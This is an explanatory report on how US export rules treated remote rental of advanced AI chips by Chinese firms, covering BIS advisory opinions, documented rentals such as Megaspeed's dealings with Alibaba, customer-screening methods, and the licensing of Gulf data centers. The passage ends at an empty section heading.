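# Remote access by Chinese firms to AI chips hosted in the Gulf

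## Why renting a chip did not count as exporting it, 2009 to mid-2025

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company can rent time on such chips in another country and use them over a network. This is usually called remote access. Large data centers under construction in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia could offer it on a big scale, and whether Chinese firms may be customers matters a good deal to US policy.

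For years no US export control barred the act of renting Gulf-hosted AI chips to Chinese firms, until a new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of these controls, took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), supplying advanced chips now requires a licence if a party knows that a data center will use them to give a Chinese-headquartered company more than a set amount of computing power. As of December 2026, rentals below that amount do not trigger the new requirement.

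### Clusters, rentals and licences

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of multiplications and additions at once. Training a model means feeding it data and adjusting its numerical weights until its outputs improve. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Training a leading model takes a cluster of thousands of chips, with fast connections that let them work on one job together. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sought to control these large clusters because developers cannot train the most advanced models without them.

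A company can use a cluster of AI chips without owning it. A data center operator buys the chips, houses and powers them, and sells time on them, a business called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The chips stay in the data center while the customer logs in remotely, sends its data and programs, and copies back the results, which may include a trained model.

BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The EAR regulate three kinds of movement: an export from the United States, a reexport from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer, meaning a change of user or use within a foreign country. Whether a movement needs a licence can depend on the destination (any buyer in China), the user (a Chinese-owned firm, wherever it is) or the use (a missile programme, for example). These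 rules are written for cases in which someone sends or hands over an item.

### The advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014

In a rental, the item is hard to identify. In October 2008 a company asked BIS whether the EAR applied to firms that sold computing capacity over the internet for storing data or running programs. BIS (2009) answered on 13 January that the service itself was outside the regulations, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

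BIS's position covered only the computing itself. A provider that also sent the customer controlled software or a non-public manual would be exporting that software or technology. If the customer took data out of the system, the provider was not the exporter of that data. The provider also did not have to ask about a customer's nationality, because the service was not subject to the EAR.

Weapons work was an exception. A US person needed a licence for any service they knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. BIS held that selling computing capacity could be such a service. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider could be liable without having proof of how the service would be used.

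The letter also covered computers exported from the United States under a particular licence exception, which prohibited nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, from using them "either physically or computationally". BIS confirmed that such a limit could bind a cloud provider that had received one of these computers, but held that it did not apply where a cloud drew on many systems at once and nobody could tell which machine a user had reached. The EAR could therefore already restrict who logged in to a computer if the restriction was a condition of the computer's export, but BIS declined to treat the login itself as an export.

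In the letter, BIS replied to one company on the facts it had presented and warned that different facts might lead to different obligations. In that case, customers shared a pool of machines and the provider could not see what they ran. The reasoning about shared machines arguably does not apply to a long lease of an identifiable block of AI chips to a single customer. The central point still applies, because even a customer with a dedicated cluster receives no chip.

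BIS reached the same conclusion in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which concerned software that customers use on a US server without downloading it. BIS reasoned that a foreign user sends data in and gets processed data back, so no software is exported. DeButts (2014), summarising the letter for technology companies, counted it as the third BIS opinion on cloud services and thought it completed the guidance on how to serve foreign customers without an export licence. The opinion extended the 2009 reasoning to software and did not revisit the rental of hardware.

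### What the chip controls of 2022 and 2023 covered

The reasoning became more important on 7 October 2022, when BIS first restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and computers containing them. BIS revised and widened these controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023.

The 2023 rule measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

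TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. The formula contains a 2 because each operation is a multiplication followed by an addition. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. A chip that performs 150 trillion of these operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, which is where the strictest category begins. (Chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more also fall into it if their performance per square millimetre is high enough.) BIS put the H200, a data center chip from the US company Nvidia, below 21,000 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Aggregate TPP is the sum over many chips. The November 2026 rule sets the threshold at an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000, so a customer would need at least 572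 H200s to pass it.

The destinations come from lists in the EAR. Country Group D:5 covers the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that China includes Hong Kong for this purpose. The chip rules name Macau separately and treat it the same way. Country Group A:5 contains favoured partners, mostly US allies; the UAE joined it only in July 2026. Under the 2023 rule, chips needed a licence to go to any country in three groups of concern, D:1, D:4 and D:5, unless it was also in A:5 or a smaller partner group, A:6. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were both in D:4.

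Suppose, then, that a company with its headquarters in Shanghai wants the use of 1,000 controlled chips.

| What the company does | After October 2022 | After October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the chips for Shanghai | Licence needed | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |
| Buys them for a subsidiary outside China and Macau | Generally no licence needed under the chip controls | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial in the Gulf |
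| Rents them abroad from a non-Chinese operator | No licence needed for the rental | No licence needed for the rental, though the operator may need one to obtain the chips |

The controls were written for cases like the purchase for Shanghai. In January 2026 BIS softened its policy and began reviewing applications for the H200 and similar models case by case, but exporters still need a licence.

The 2023 rule made the most difference for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. The 2022 controls depended mainly on where the chips were going, and BIS later cited, in its Diffusion Rule, credible public reporting that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries. The 2023 rule therefore added an ownership test, which required a licence for chips going to any entity with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5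 country, even if the entity was receiving them in a friendly state. BIS gave the example of a Chinese-headquartered cloud provider operating abroad. Exports to the Gulf needed a licence anyway because of the destination, but the owner's nationality determined how BIS would review the application, with approval presumed for most buyers and denial presumed for Chinese-owned ones. The ownership test is still law, which BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 after some exporters had come to doubt it, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

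None of this applied to rentals. The ownership test applies to whoever receives the chips, and in a rental that is the operator. BIS also had a control on chips for supercomputers, but it covered only supercomputers in, or on their way to, China and the other D:5 countries, so it did not cover one in Abu Dhabi with a user in Shanghai. Chinese companies could therefore rent these chips in large numbers without the licence they needed to buy even one, at home or abroad.

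An operator in the Gulf needed a licence to bring the chips in, and BIS could attach conditions about customers to that licence. BIS could not do this in countries where no licence was necessary.

### Three attempts to reach the rental

In its October 2023 rule, BIS asked for comments on what further regulation might be warranted where customers use IaaS providers to develop large AI models with "potential capabilities of concern". It asked how a provider would recognise that a customer was developing such a model, and whether providers could comply with new rules. It also invited proposals for limits built into chips, such as letting a set of up to 256 AI processors exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the set. Such a limit would hold back large-scale training without any need to identify the customer. BIS also asked how an exporter could find out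 where a foreign company's ultimate parent has its headquarters, a difficulty that would also arise in screening rental customers.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud providers, and foreign resellers of their services, to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Providers would also have had to report certain large training runs by those customers. The rule would not by itself have required a licence to serve a Chinese customer. The department had not issued a final version by mid-2025, and the proposal's status since then is unclear.

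The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 15 January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, went further. It required a licence to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, anywhere in the world, with exceptions for trusted countries and buyers. It addressed remote access by requiring promises from buyers. A summary on the legal site JD Supra describes an exception for 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. For certain transactions under this exception, the final recipient had to certify that it would not transfer the chips outside those places, "including through the provision of Infrastructure-as-a-Service" access. If the chips exceeded a cumulative total processing performance (TPP) of 253,000,000, equivalent to more than 12,000 H200s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first shipment.

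This repeated the 2009 approach on a much larger scale, with a limit on use that applied wherever the hardware went. It did not change the old opinion's premise. BIS was still licensing the movement of chips and weights, and it could regulate the rental only because the buyer had given an undertaking.

### The guidance of May 2025

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule, but they never had to because that month Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce in charge of BIS, told the agency not to enforce it, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*. The Diffusion Rule was not formally rescinded until the rule of November 2026.

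On 13 May BIS (2025) also issued a two-page policy statement on chips used to train AI models, which it called an update to its earlier advisory opinions. It listed activities that may need a licence when there is knowledge that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence:

- supplying advanced chips to any party, such as a foreign IaaS provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train models for companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country, or in Macau;
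- changing the use or user of chips that an IaaS provider already has, knowing that they will go to such training;
- any support or service by a US person that the person knows will, or may, assist such training.

The item about chips already in place is the most interesting legally. In 2009 BIS had asked whether anything was sent to the customer, but here it asked whether the chip's use had changed, which can happen without the chip moving. BIS added that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List, its list of parties subject to special licence requirements, for training models that could support such uses, even if the companies had broken no rule.

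How much this would restrain operators depended on what BIS could assume they knew. BIS warned companies not to "self-blind". Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* argued that the statement put IaaS providers on notice about Chinese customers, so BIS might in some cases impute knowledge to those providers. Companion guidance, summarised in Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related to Artificial Intelligence*, recommended checking where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters and giving additional scrutiny to data centers able to run more than 10 megawatts of advanced chips. A cautious operator could read this as a reason to turn Chinese customers away.

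Doing so was not mandatory. The statement did not cover a Chinese company that was training a commercial model and had no known link to weapons or military intelligence, however many chips it rented. BIS wrote only about training, not inference, although the older exception for weapons work covered any computing service that a US person knew would directly assist such work. BIS also did not withdraw the 2009 opinion, which it still listed on its website in May 2026. So in the summer of 2025, the company in Shanghai could still rent its 1,000 chips abroad for ordinary commercial work without a US export licence, unless the operator had accepted a condition against serving such customers in order to get the chips.

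## What Chinese firms have rented abroad, and whether operators can screen them

Chinese companies made wide use of this freedom. The publicly known rentals mostly involve Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba, three of China's largest technology companies, and data centers in Southeast Asia. Much of the information about them comes from leaked records, corporate filings and people who spoke to journalists anonymously. None of the rentals described here used chips in the Gulf, but they show how the business works and what an operator can find out about a Chinese customer.

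### Documented rentals, 2023 to 2026

Two of the cases appear in a February 2026 letter urging Senate leaders to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power to regulate remote access. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), sent it with three other signatories. The older case involves iFlytek, a Chinese AI company under US sanctions for human rights violations. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that iFlytek had used restricted Nvidia chips through cloud providers. The letter does not identify the operators, the country or the number of chips. The sanctions limited what suppliers could send to iFlytek, but BIS did not regard computing time as something sent.

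In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data that they planned to use to build AI models on Nvidia chips in local data centers. The Wall Street Journal first reported the trip, and Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) covered the Malaysian government's response. An operator that checked only for logins from China would have missed these users because they had come in person.

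By late 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asia, according to two people cited in Fudzilla's *Chinese firms get their Nvidia fix in Southeast Asia* (2025). They said training abroad had grown steadily since April, when the US moved to restrict sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China. A data center operator in Singapore called the business "all legally compliant".

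The other case in the letter to the Senate comes from Barron's, which reported in December 2025 that Tencent had secured the use of 15,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese cloud provider. Blackwell chips are a newer generation than the H200. The signatories, who wanted to end such deals, accepted that this one broke no export restriction because Tencent did not own the chips.

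A larger deal followed in Malaysia, where ByteDance planned to use about 500 Blackwell systems containing some 36,000 B200 chips, the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026. According to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026), the server assembler Aivres would sell the hardware to Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian firm, which would run it for ByteDance. The Decoder added that the chips would stay in Malaysia and that ByteDance was also in talks about capacity in Indonesia. Tencent had used the same arrangement in Japan, and ByteDance's was lawful on the same grounds if Aolani was not Chinese-owned. Aolani's spokesperson put the hardware it was then running at about $100 million, so the $2.5 billion ByteDance deal would have added roughly 25 times that amount.

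In the most recent case, the British operator Nscale has about $3 billion in leases with Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Tencent, according to a Financial Times report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). Under one lease, Tencent is to use 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia. That is far above the threshold in the November 2026 rule, so the lease now depends on a licence.

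### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the best-documented of these operators and the only one known to be under criminal investigation in the United States. Its main customer was Alibaba. *Alibaba, Megaspeed's backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays the New York Times' description of the arrangement. Alibaba committed to being a customer, and Megaspeed used that commitment to raise money, buy Nvidia chips and place them in data centers that other companies ran. Alibaba and its customers could then use the chips remotely. Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix operated the chips at one site in Johor, Malaysia, built by the conglomerate YTL.

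Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024 and paid it up to $474 million in advance that June, according to Bloomberg reporting recounted in *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026). Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week. A person close to Alibaba described the payment as a deposit, which is normal for young cloud companies that wait for a guaranteed customer before buying chips.

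Reuters later reviewed internal records covering 2024 and 2025, which show about $13.3 billion in contracts, deposits, loans and overlapping transactions. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest entries. Speedmatrix's orders include 6,516 servers with H100 or H200 chips (about 52,000 chips at the usual eight per server) and 249 computing modules with GB300 chips for $804 million.

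Some of the figures match. One agreement with Apex covers 2,248 computing modules, and one of Speedmatrix's orders is for 2,248 H200 servers. Another agreement adds 44,820 petaflops of capacity for Apex (one petaflop is 10^15 calculations per second). Divided by 249 modules, that is exactly 180 petaflops each, about what a rack of 72 Blackwell chips can do with 16-bit numbers. It looks as though Megaspeed bought hardware to fill particular orders from Alibaba. However, Reuters could not establish which orders suppliers had fulfilled, who used all the equipment or whether Megaspeed had any export licences it needed.

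US investigators were looking into whether Megaspeed had moved chips into China, and whether it was in practice a Chinese company despite its registration in Singapore, according to Crypto News Navigator's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. Renting chips to Alibaba was not in itself the suspected offence. If Megaspeed was Chinese, the chips it bought would have required a licence under the 2023 ownership test. Bloomberg also found that Megaspeed had imported more chips than its known data centers seemed to contain. Two people told the New York Times that chips meant for data centers of this kind were sometimes smuggled into China.

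No public finding confirms either suspicion. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, and the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation, according to a government statement reported in The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). In November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four other companies on the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips, and it intends to fight the listing. Megaspeed says that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found no evidence of violations, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied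 to China Scrutiny* (2026). CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has also hired an American law firm to count its chips.

### The total, and the Gulf

Estimates of how much computing power Chinese firms rent abroad vary widely. Analysts usually measure it in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that Chinese AI companies got about 24% of their computing power from remote access to overseas data centers and about 22% from smuggled chips. *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존* (정, 2026) also reports the institute's forecast, based on trends before the November rule, that remote access would grow from 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

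*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from supply instead. Cloud providers headquartered in the US account for about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. After allowing for what American AI labs rent, the analysis estimates that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million. The top of that range is an implausible ceiling, since ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts all the computing power China has access to, including domestic chips, at about an eighth of the same 20 million, or 2.5 million.

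The Tencent and ByteDance deals with public chip counts total 57,000 Blackwell chips, or perhaps 140,000 H100-equivalents. If the Institute for Progress is roughly right, most of what Chinese firms rent is outside those deals. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was still working out how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas.

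The known links to the Gulf are indirect. The Dubai company Damac has reportedly supplied Alibaba with Nvidia computing infrastructure, but 정 does not say where it is, and the project that Damac dropped the day after the November rule took effect was in Malaysia. Alibaba Cloud (2026) plans to expand its own data centers in the UAE. That would make it an operator there, and under the ownership test it would need a licence to receive controlled chips.

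The lack of known cases in the Gulf is only weak evidence that no Chinese firm has rented controlled chips there. Apex signed with Megaspeed in January 2024, and details of their dealings were still coming out almost three years later. However, the known cases may be elsewhere because Gulf operators needed a licence for their chips, while non-Chinese operators in Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore generally didn't need one until November 2026.

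### How an operator checks a customer

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking, where they establish who a client is. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed them for computing in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), partly to close gaps in the export controls. Heim, Egan and others developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which describes how providers could keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules.

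Apex shows how the steps would work. An operator approached by Apex in early 2024 would first have confirmed its identity from registration papers, which showed a Singapore company set up in July 2023. It would then have traced Apex's ownership to its ultimate parent, Alibaba, which is headquartered in China. A search of sanctions lists would not have turned up Apex, because BIS did not list it until November 2026. The payment was a stronger warning sign, since a company less than a year old does not normally have $474 million for a deposit. The operator would also have asked what the chips were for and whether Apex could let others use them. The second question matters because Alibaba sells cloud services itself. Once the rental began, the operator could have compared actual usage with what Apex had declared.

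The ownership check would have been enough to identify Apex as a Chinese customer, but Megaspeed's case shows how it can fail. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) traces Megaspeed's ownership to another Singapore company, Swiftdata, and the only listed officers of the two firms are two Singapore citizens. But the Singapore government described Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman and former chief executive, as one of Megaspeed's key controllers. Police warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. A supplier that relied on the company register would have found no sign of her, though it might have noticed that Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million to $3 billion in a year.

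In January 2026, BIS added know-your-customer (KYC) terms to its policy on chips licensed for export to China. An exporter that wants case-by-case review for chips such as the H200 must get information and assurances from the buyer. The table compares these terms with the steps above.

| Check | What an operator needs to know | BIS terms for chips licensed to China |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which legal entity is renting | The exporter gives BIS a description of the buyer's KYC procedures |
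| Ownership | Where the ultimate parent has its headquarters | The exporter lists the intended remote users that are in China or seven other places, or have a parent there |
| Sanctions lists | Whether the customer or its owners are listed | Listed parties and military users may not have remote access |
| Payment | Who is paying, and whether that fits the customer | No specific term |
| Stated use | What the chips will do | No military, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons use |
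| Resale | Who else may use the chips or the results | No transfer of trained model weights to undisclosed users without permission from BIS |
| Monitoring | Whether usage matches the declaration | The buyer must manage and limit rentals to prevent unauthorised access, but BIS sets no method |

Chinese companies can still be customers under these terms, but exporters must disclose them and exclude certain users. Much of the information comes from the buyer, although BIS has promised to check the certifications routinely. From January 2026, an operator in China that received H200s under this policy had to name its Chinese remote users, while an operator in Malaysia serving the same companies had no such duty until November.

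Less is public about the hyperscalers, the few companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google that run cloud data centers worldwide. If they track how much computing power Chinese companies rent, they do not publish it, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* says they are not known to share it with the US government. The cases above mostly involve small or young operators, so they are poor evidence of how well a hyperscaler would screen customers.

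### Whether screening works

Egan and Heim argued in 2023 that controlling access to computing is more precise than controlling chip sales, because a provider can limit how much each customer uses and suspend access at any time. Brad Carson of ARI, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations and the two other signatories of the 2026 letter saw cloud access, as it then stood, as a loophole that Chinese companies were exploiting on a massive scale. These positions are partly compatible, because the signatories wanted BIS to have power over remote access, and any rule BIS wrote would still rely on operators to know their customers. It is harder to say how well operators can do that when a customer has something to hide, and whether they will want to.

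The known rentals are weak evidence of how often operators would detect a customer that hid its identity. Megaspeed had contracts with a subsidiary of Alibaba, and Datasection and Aolani appear to have known whom they were serving. But these rentals were lawful, so Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba had little reason to disguise themselves. A customer that now needs a licence it is unlikely to get has much more reason to rent through a shell company or a reseller.

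Resale makes screening difficult even when every company uses its real name. Speedmatrix ran the chips in Malaysia and had cloud service agreements with its Singapore parent, Megaspeed. Megaspeed served Apex, a company owned by Alibaba, which had customers of its own. The New York Times reported that Alibaba had co-founded Zhejiang Lab, a research institute with strong ties to China's military, but could not establish whether the lab had used any of Megaspeed's chips. Alibaba denies any military work. Know-your-customer checks by the first company in such a chain would not show whether the lab had used the chips unless Alibaba also had to identify its users.

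Usage data could help with part of this. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that providers can estimate how much computing a customer has done, and whether it was training or inference, without reading the customer's data. The amount is the easier part:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

If the 36,000 B200s planned for ByteDance ran for 90 days at 40% of their peak of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second each, they would perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations. That exceeds the 10^26 reporting threshold for training runs in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Encryption can hide the model and the data, but the operator still knows how many chips it has assigned and for how long. Telling training from inference is harder because it depends on patterns in signals such as power use and network traffic, which a customer could try to disguise. The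 2024 paper makes a case that this is technically feasible, but gives no measured error rate for customers who are trying to avoid detection. A customer could also split a job among several providers, none of which would see the whole job.

Companies can cut off a customer's access, but in the case of Megaspeed they did so late. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, after investigators had asked for its sales records, but Megaspeed's records show that Speedmatrix ordered the 249 GB300 modules from Aivres in July. DayOne, a data center landlord, rented 18 megawatts to Speedmatrix, according to Free Malaysia Today's *DayOne cuts ties with Malaysian Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs* (2026). Only after the Entity Listing did DayOne decide to end the relationship within 90 days, which it needed to do to win back investors, according to sources in The Business Times'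 *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed Malaysian unit following US chip curbs* (2026). Ending a rental also doesn't affect models that the customer has already trained and copied out.

The operator's financial interest seems the most serious objection to relying on operators to screen customers. Aolani stood to grow 25-fold from one Chinese customer, and Megaspeed might never have bought its chips without Alibaba's deposit. An operator in that position has little reason to look for grounds to refuse. Outside pressure can change this, as it did with DayOne. Nvidia reportedly began requiring overseas cloud partners to have at least 51% non-Chinese business (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*), but a partner could meet that quota and still rent a great deal to Chinese firms.

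Even so, rented chips are easier to control than smuggled ones, provided they stay where they are. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, and no operator answerable to the US can switch those off. If the suspicions about Megaspeed are correct, a Chinese company's promise to rent chips also financed some that then went missing. Checking the customer's identity would not have prevented this, because an operator or inspector would have had to count the chips.

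## The Gulf campuses and the conditions on who could use them, 2023 to July 2026

The data centers planned in the Gulf are far larger than the ones Chinese firms are known to use in Southeast Asia. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt (GW) campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the US, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). According to a memo from the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, 1 GW corresponds to roughly 500,000 chips, so the full campus could hold about 2.5 million. If these were all Blackwell chips, they would equal about 6 million H100s, more than twice the total computing power that ChinaTalk estimates China has access to.

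The campus is also meant to serve customers abroad. Its planners expect US cloud companies to use it to serve people up to 3,200 km away, and the chief executive of G42, the Abu Dhabi company leading the project, has described AI services as a possible export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). In Saudi Arabia, the AI company Humain plans more than 6 GW of capacity, according to الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

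The Gulf campuses are still mostly plans. At full capacity, the UAE campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

### The owners and their ties to China

G42 and Humain are both close to their governments. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, backs Humain. Owners like these can weigh foreign policy as well as revenue when they choose customers, so they might turn away a Chinese company to please Washington or accept one to please Beijing.

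G42 used to work closely with Chinese firms. In January 2024 the House Select Committee on the CCP found that G42 had extensive ties to companies involved in Chinese surveillance and military research. By then G42 had begun to cut those ties. It told researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that it had sold its stakes in ByteDance and two other Chinese firms in November 2023. It also said it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7–2 billion, though one representative admitted that a lot of this equipment had already lost much of its value.

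CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* gives reasons to doubt that the break was complete. Bloomberg reported that G42's Chinese investments had gone to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoun also oversees. The state-owned telecoms company e& still worked with Huawei and Microsoft. China was the UAE's largest trading partner, with $82 billion of non-oil trade in 2023, and one Emirati strategist called complete decoupling "anathema". Saudi Arabia had joint ventures with Alibaba and the Chinese AI company SenseTime, and had invested $400 million in Zhipu AI, a Chinese model developer.

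The Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud and Huawei are also present in the Gulf. Alibaba Cloud has its own data centers in the UAE, and Huawei has reportedly signed up as a customer of a large solar-powered one in Dubai. A Chinese company looking for computing power there would therefore find familiar suppliers. But the ownership test applies to these suppliers, so a customer who wanted a large number of the best Nvidia chips would probably have to rent them from an American or Gulf operator.

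### Who controls the customer accounts

The company that owns a building often does not run the chips inside it. This matters because whoever opens the customer accounts is best placed to check the customers.

The first part of the Abu Dhabi campus is a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE. G42's data center company, Khazna, is developing it, according to Varghese's *New update on Stargate UAE*. OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025). Khazna also builds data centers for Microsoft, which runs its Azure cloud service in them. As of 2021, G42 owned 60% of Khazna and e& owned the rest.

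| Site | Builder or owner | Operator | Intended or known users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | G42, through Khazna | OpenAI and Oracle | US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers |
| Microsoft's UAE data centers | G42 and Khazna build them | Microsoft | Azure customers, including Emirati public bodies and companies |
| Humain's data centers | Humain | Presumably Humain | Some government services |

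At Stargate UAE, a Chinese company would presumably have to apply to Oracle or OpenAI. Microsoft's sites are less simple because Core42, G42's cloud company, developed a platform with Microsoft for the UAE's government and regulated industries. Core42's software encrypts customers' data so that a foreign government that obtained it could not read it. This protects Emirati health records, for instance, but US officials would have to use account records and usage data to find out what a customer was doing.

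Humain's position is the least clear. It bought chips in its own name, which suggests that it would do its own screening.

### From the Microsoft deal to the approvals of November 2025

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and the two companies signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the agreement is a contract between the companies, which Microsoft said they had developed in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. It covers physical security, export controls and know-your-customer checks, among other things.

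The text of Microsoft's agreement with G42 is not public, but Microsoft executives described parts of it to Reuters in May 2024, according to Asia Financial's *Microsoft Says UAE Deal Could See Transfer of US Chips, AI Tech*. They said G42 would identify who was using Microsoft's technology and would not let Chinese firms train AI models with it. If G42 broke the agreement, Microsoft could impose financial penalties, enforce them through arbitration in London and seize G42's assets in many countries. Michael McCaul, the Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that Congress had not received a comprehensive briefing and worried that the safeguards were inadequate.

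In September 2024, the US government set its own terms when it licensed chips for a Microsoft-operated site. People familiar with the deal described them in Axios' *Scoop* (2024). Microsoft had to prevent access to the facility by personnel from Country Group D:5 or on the Entity List. This covered people physically in China, the Chinese government and anyone working for an organisation headquartered in China. The licence also prohibited using the chips to train models for people from D:5 countries.

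No other Gulf licence has such specific terms on the public record, but these are still ambiguous. If "access to the facility" included remote access, Microsoft could not serve Chinese companies from it. If it only meant entering the building, a Chinese company might still have been able to rent the chips for inference, because the terms explicitly banned use only for training.

The May 2025 agreement applied to more than one company. The UAE promised strict measures against diversion, and the two governments said they would work together on KYC checks for the new campus. They reserved its computing power for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". That phrase limits who may run a cloud business on the campus but does not by itself prevent a Chinese company from being a customer, so keeping Chinese customers out depended largely on the KYC checks. The UAE also agreed to cut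 its AI ties with China in return for US technology, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* reports that the Commerce Department issued no licences for the chips for months after Trump's visit. Microsoft got one in September 2025, for the equivalent of 60,400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. Microsoft (2025) said the new licence had "updated and stringent" safeguards but did not list them.

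In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each, far fewer than the 100,000 a year G42 had sought or the 600,000 over three years Humain had announced. According to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and the Bureau of Industry and Security would monitor whether they did. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, called the decision a milestone in a trusted partnership, according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025).

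The department did not say what the requirements were. In January 2026 the Middle East Institute asked it to publish them, mainly so that companies would know what they had to do before investing. Publication would also have shown whether G42 and Humain could rent to Chinese firms. The licences probably restricted this, given the terms Microsoft had accepted a year earlier, but outsiders could not tell whether any restriction covered inference, small rentals or customers using a reseller.

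### What the CSIS researchers saw

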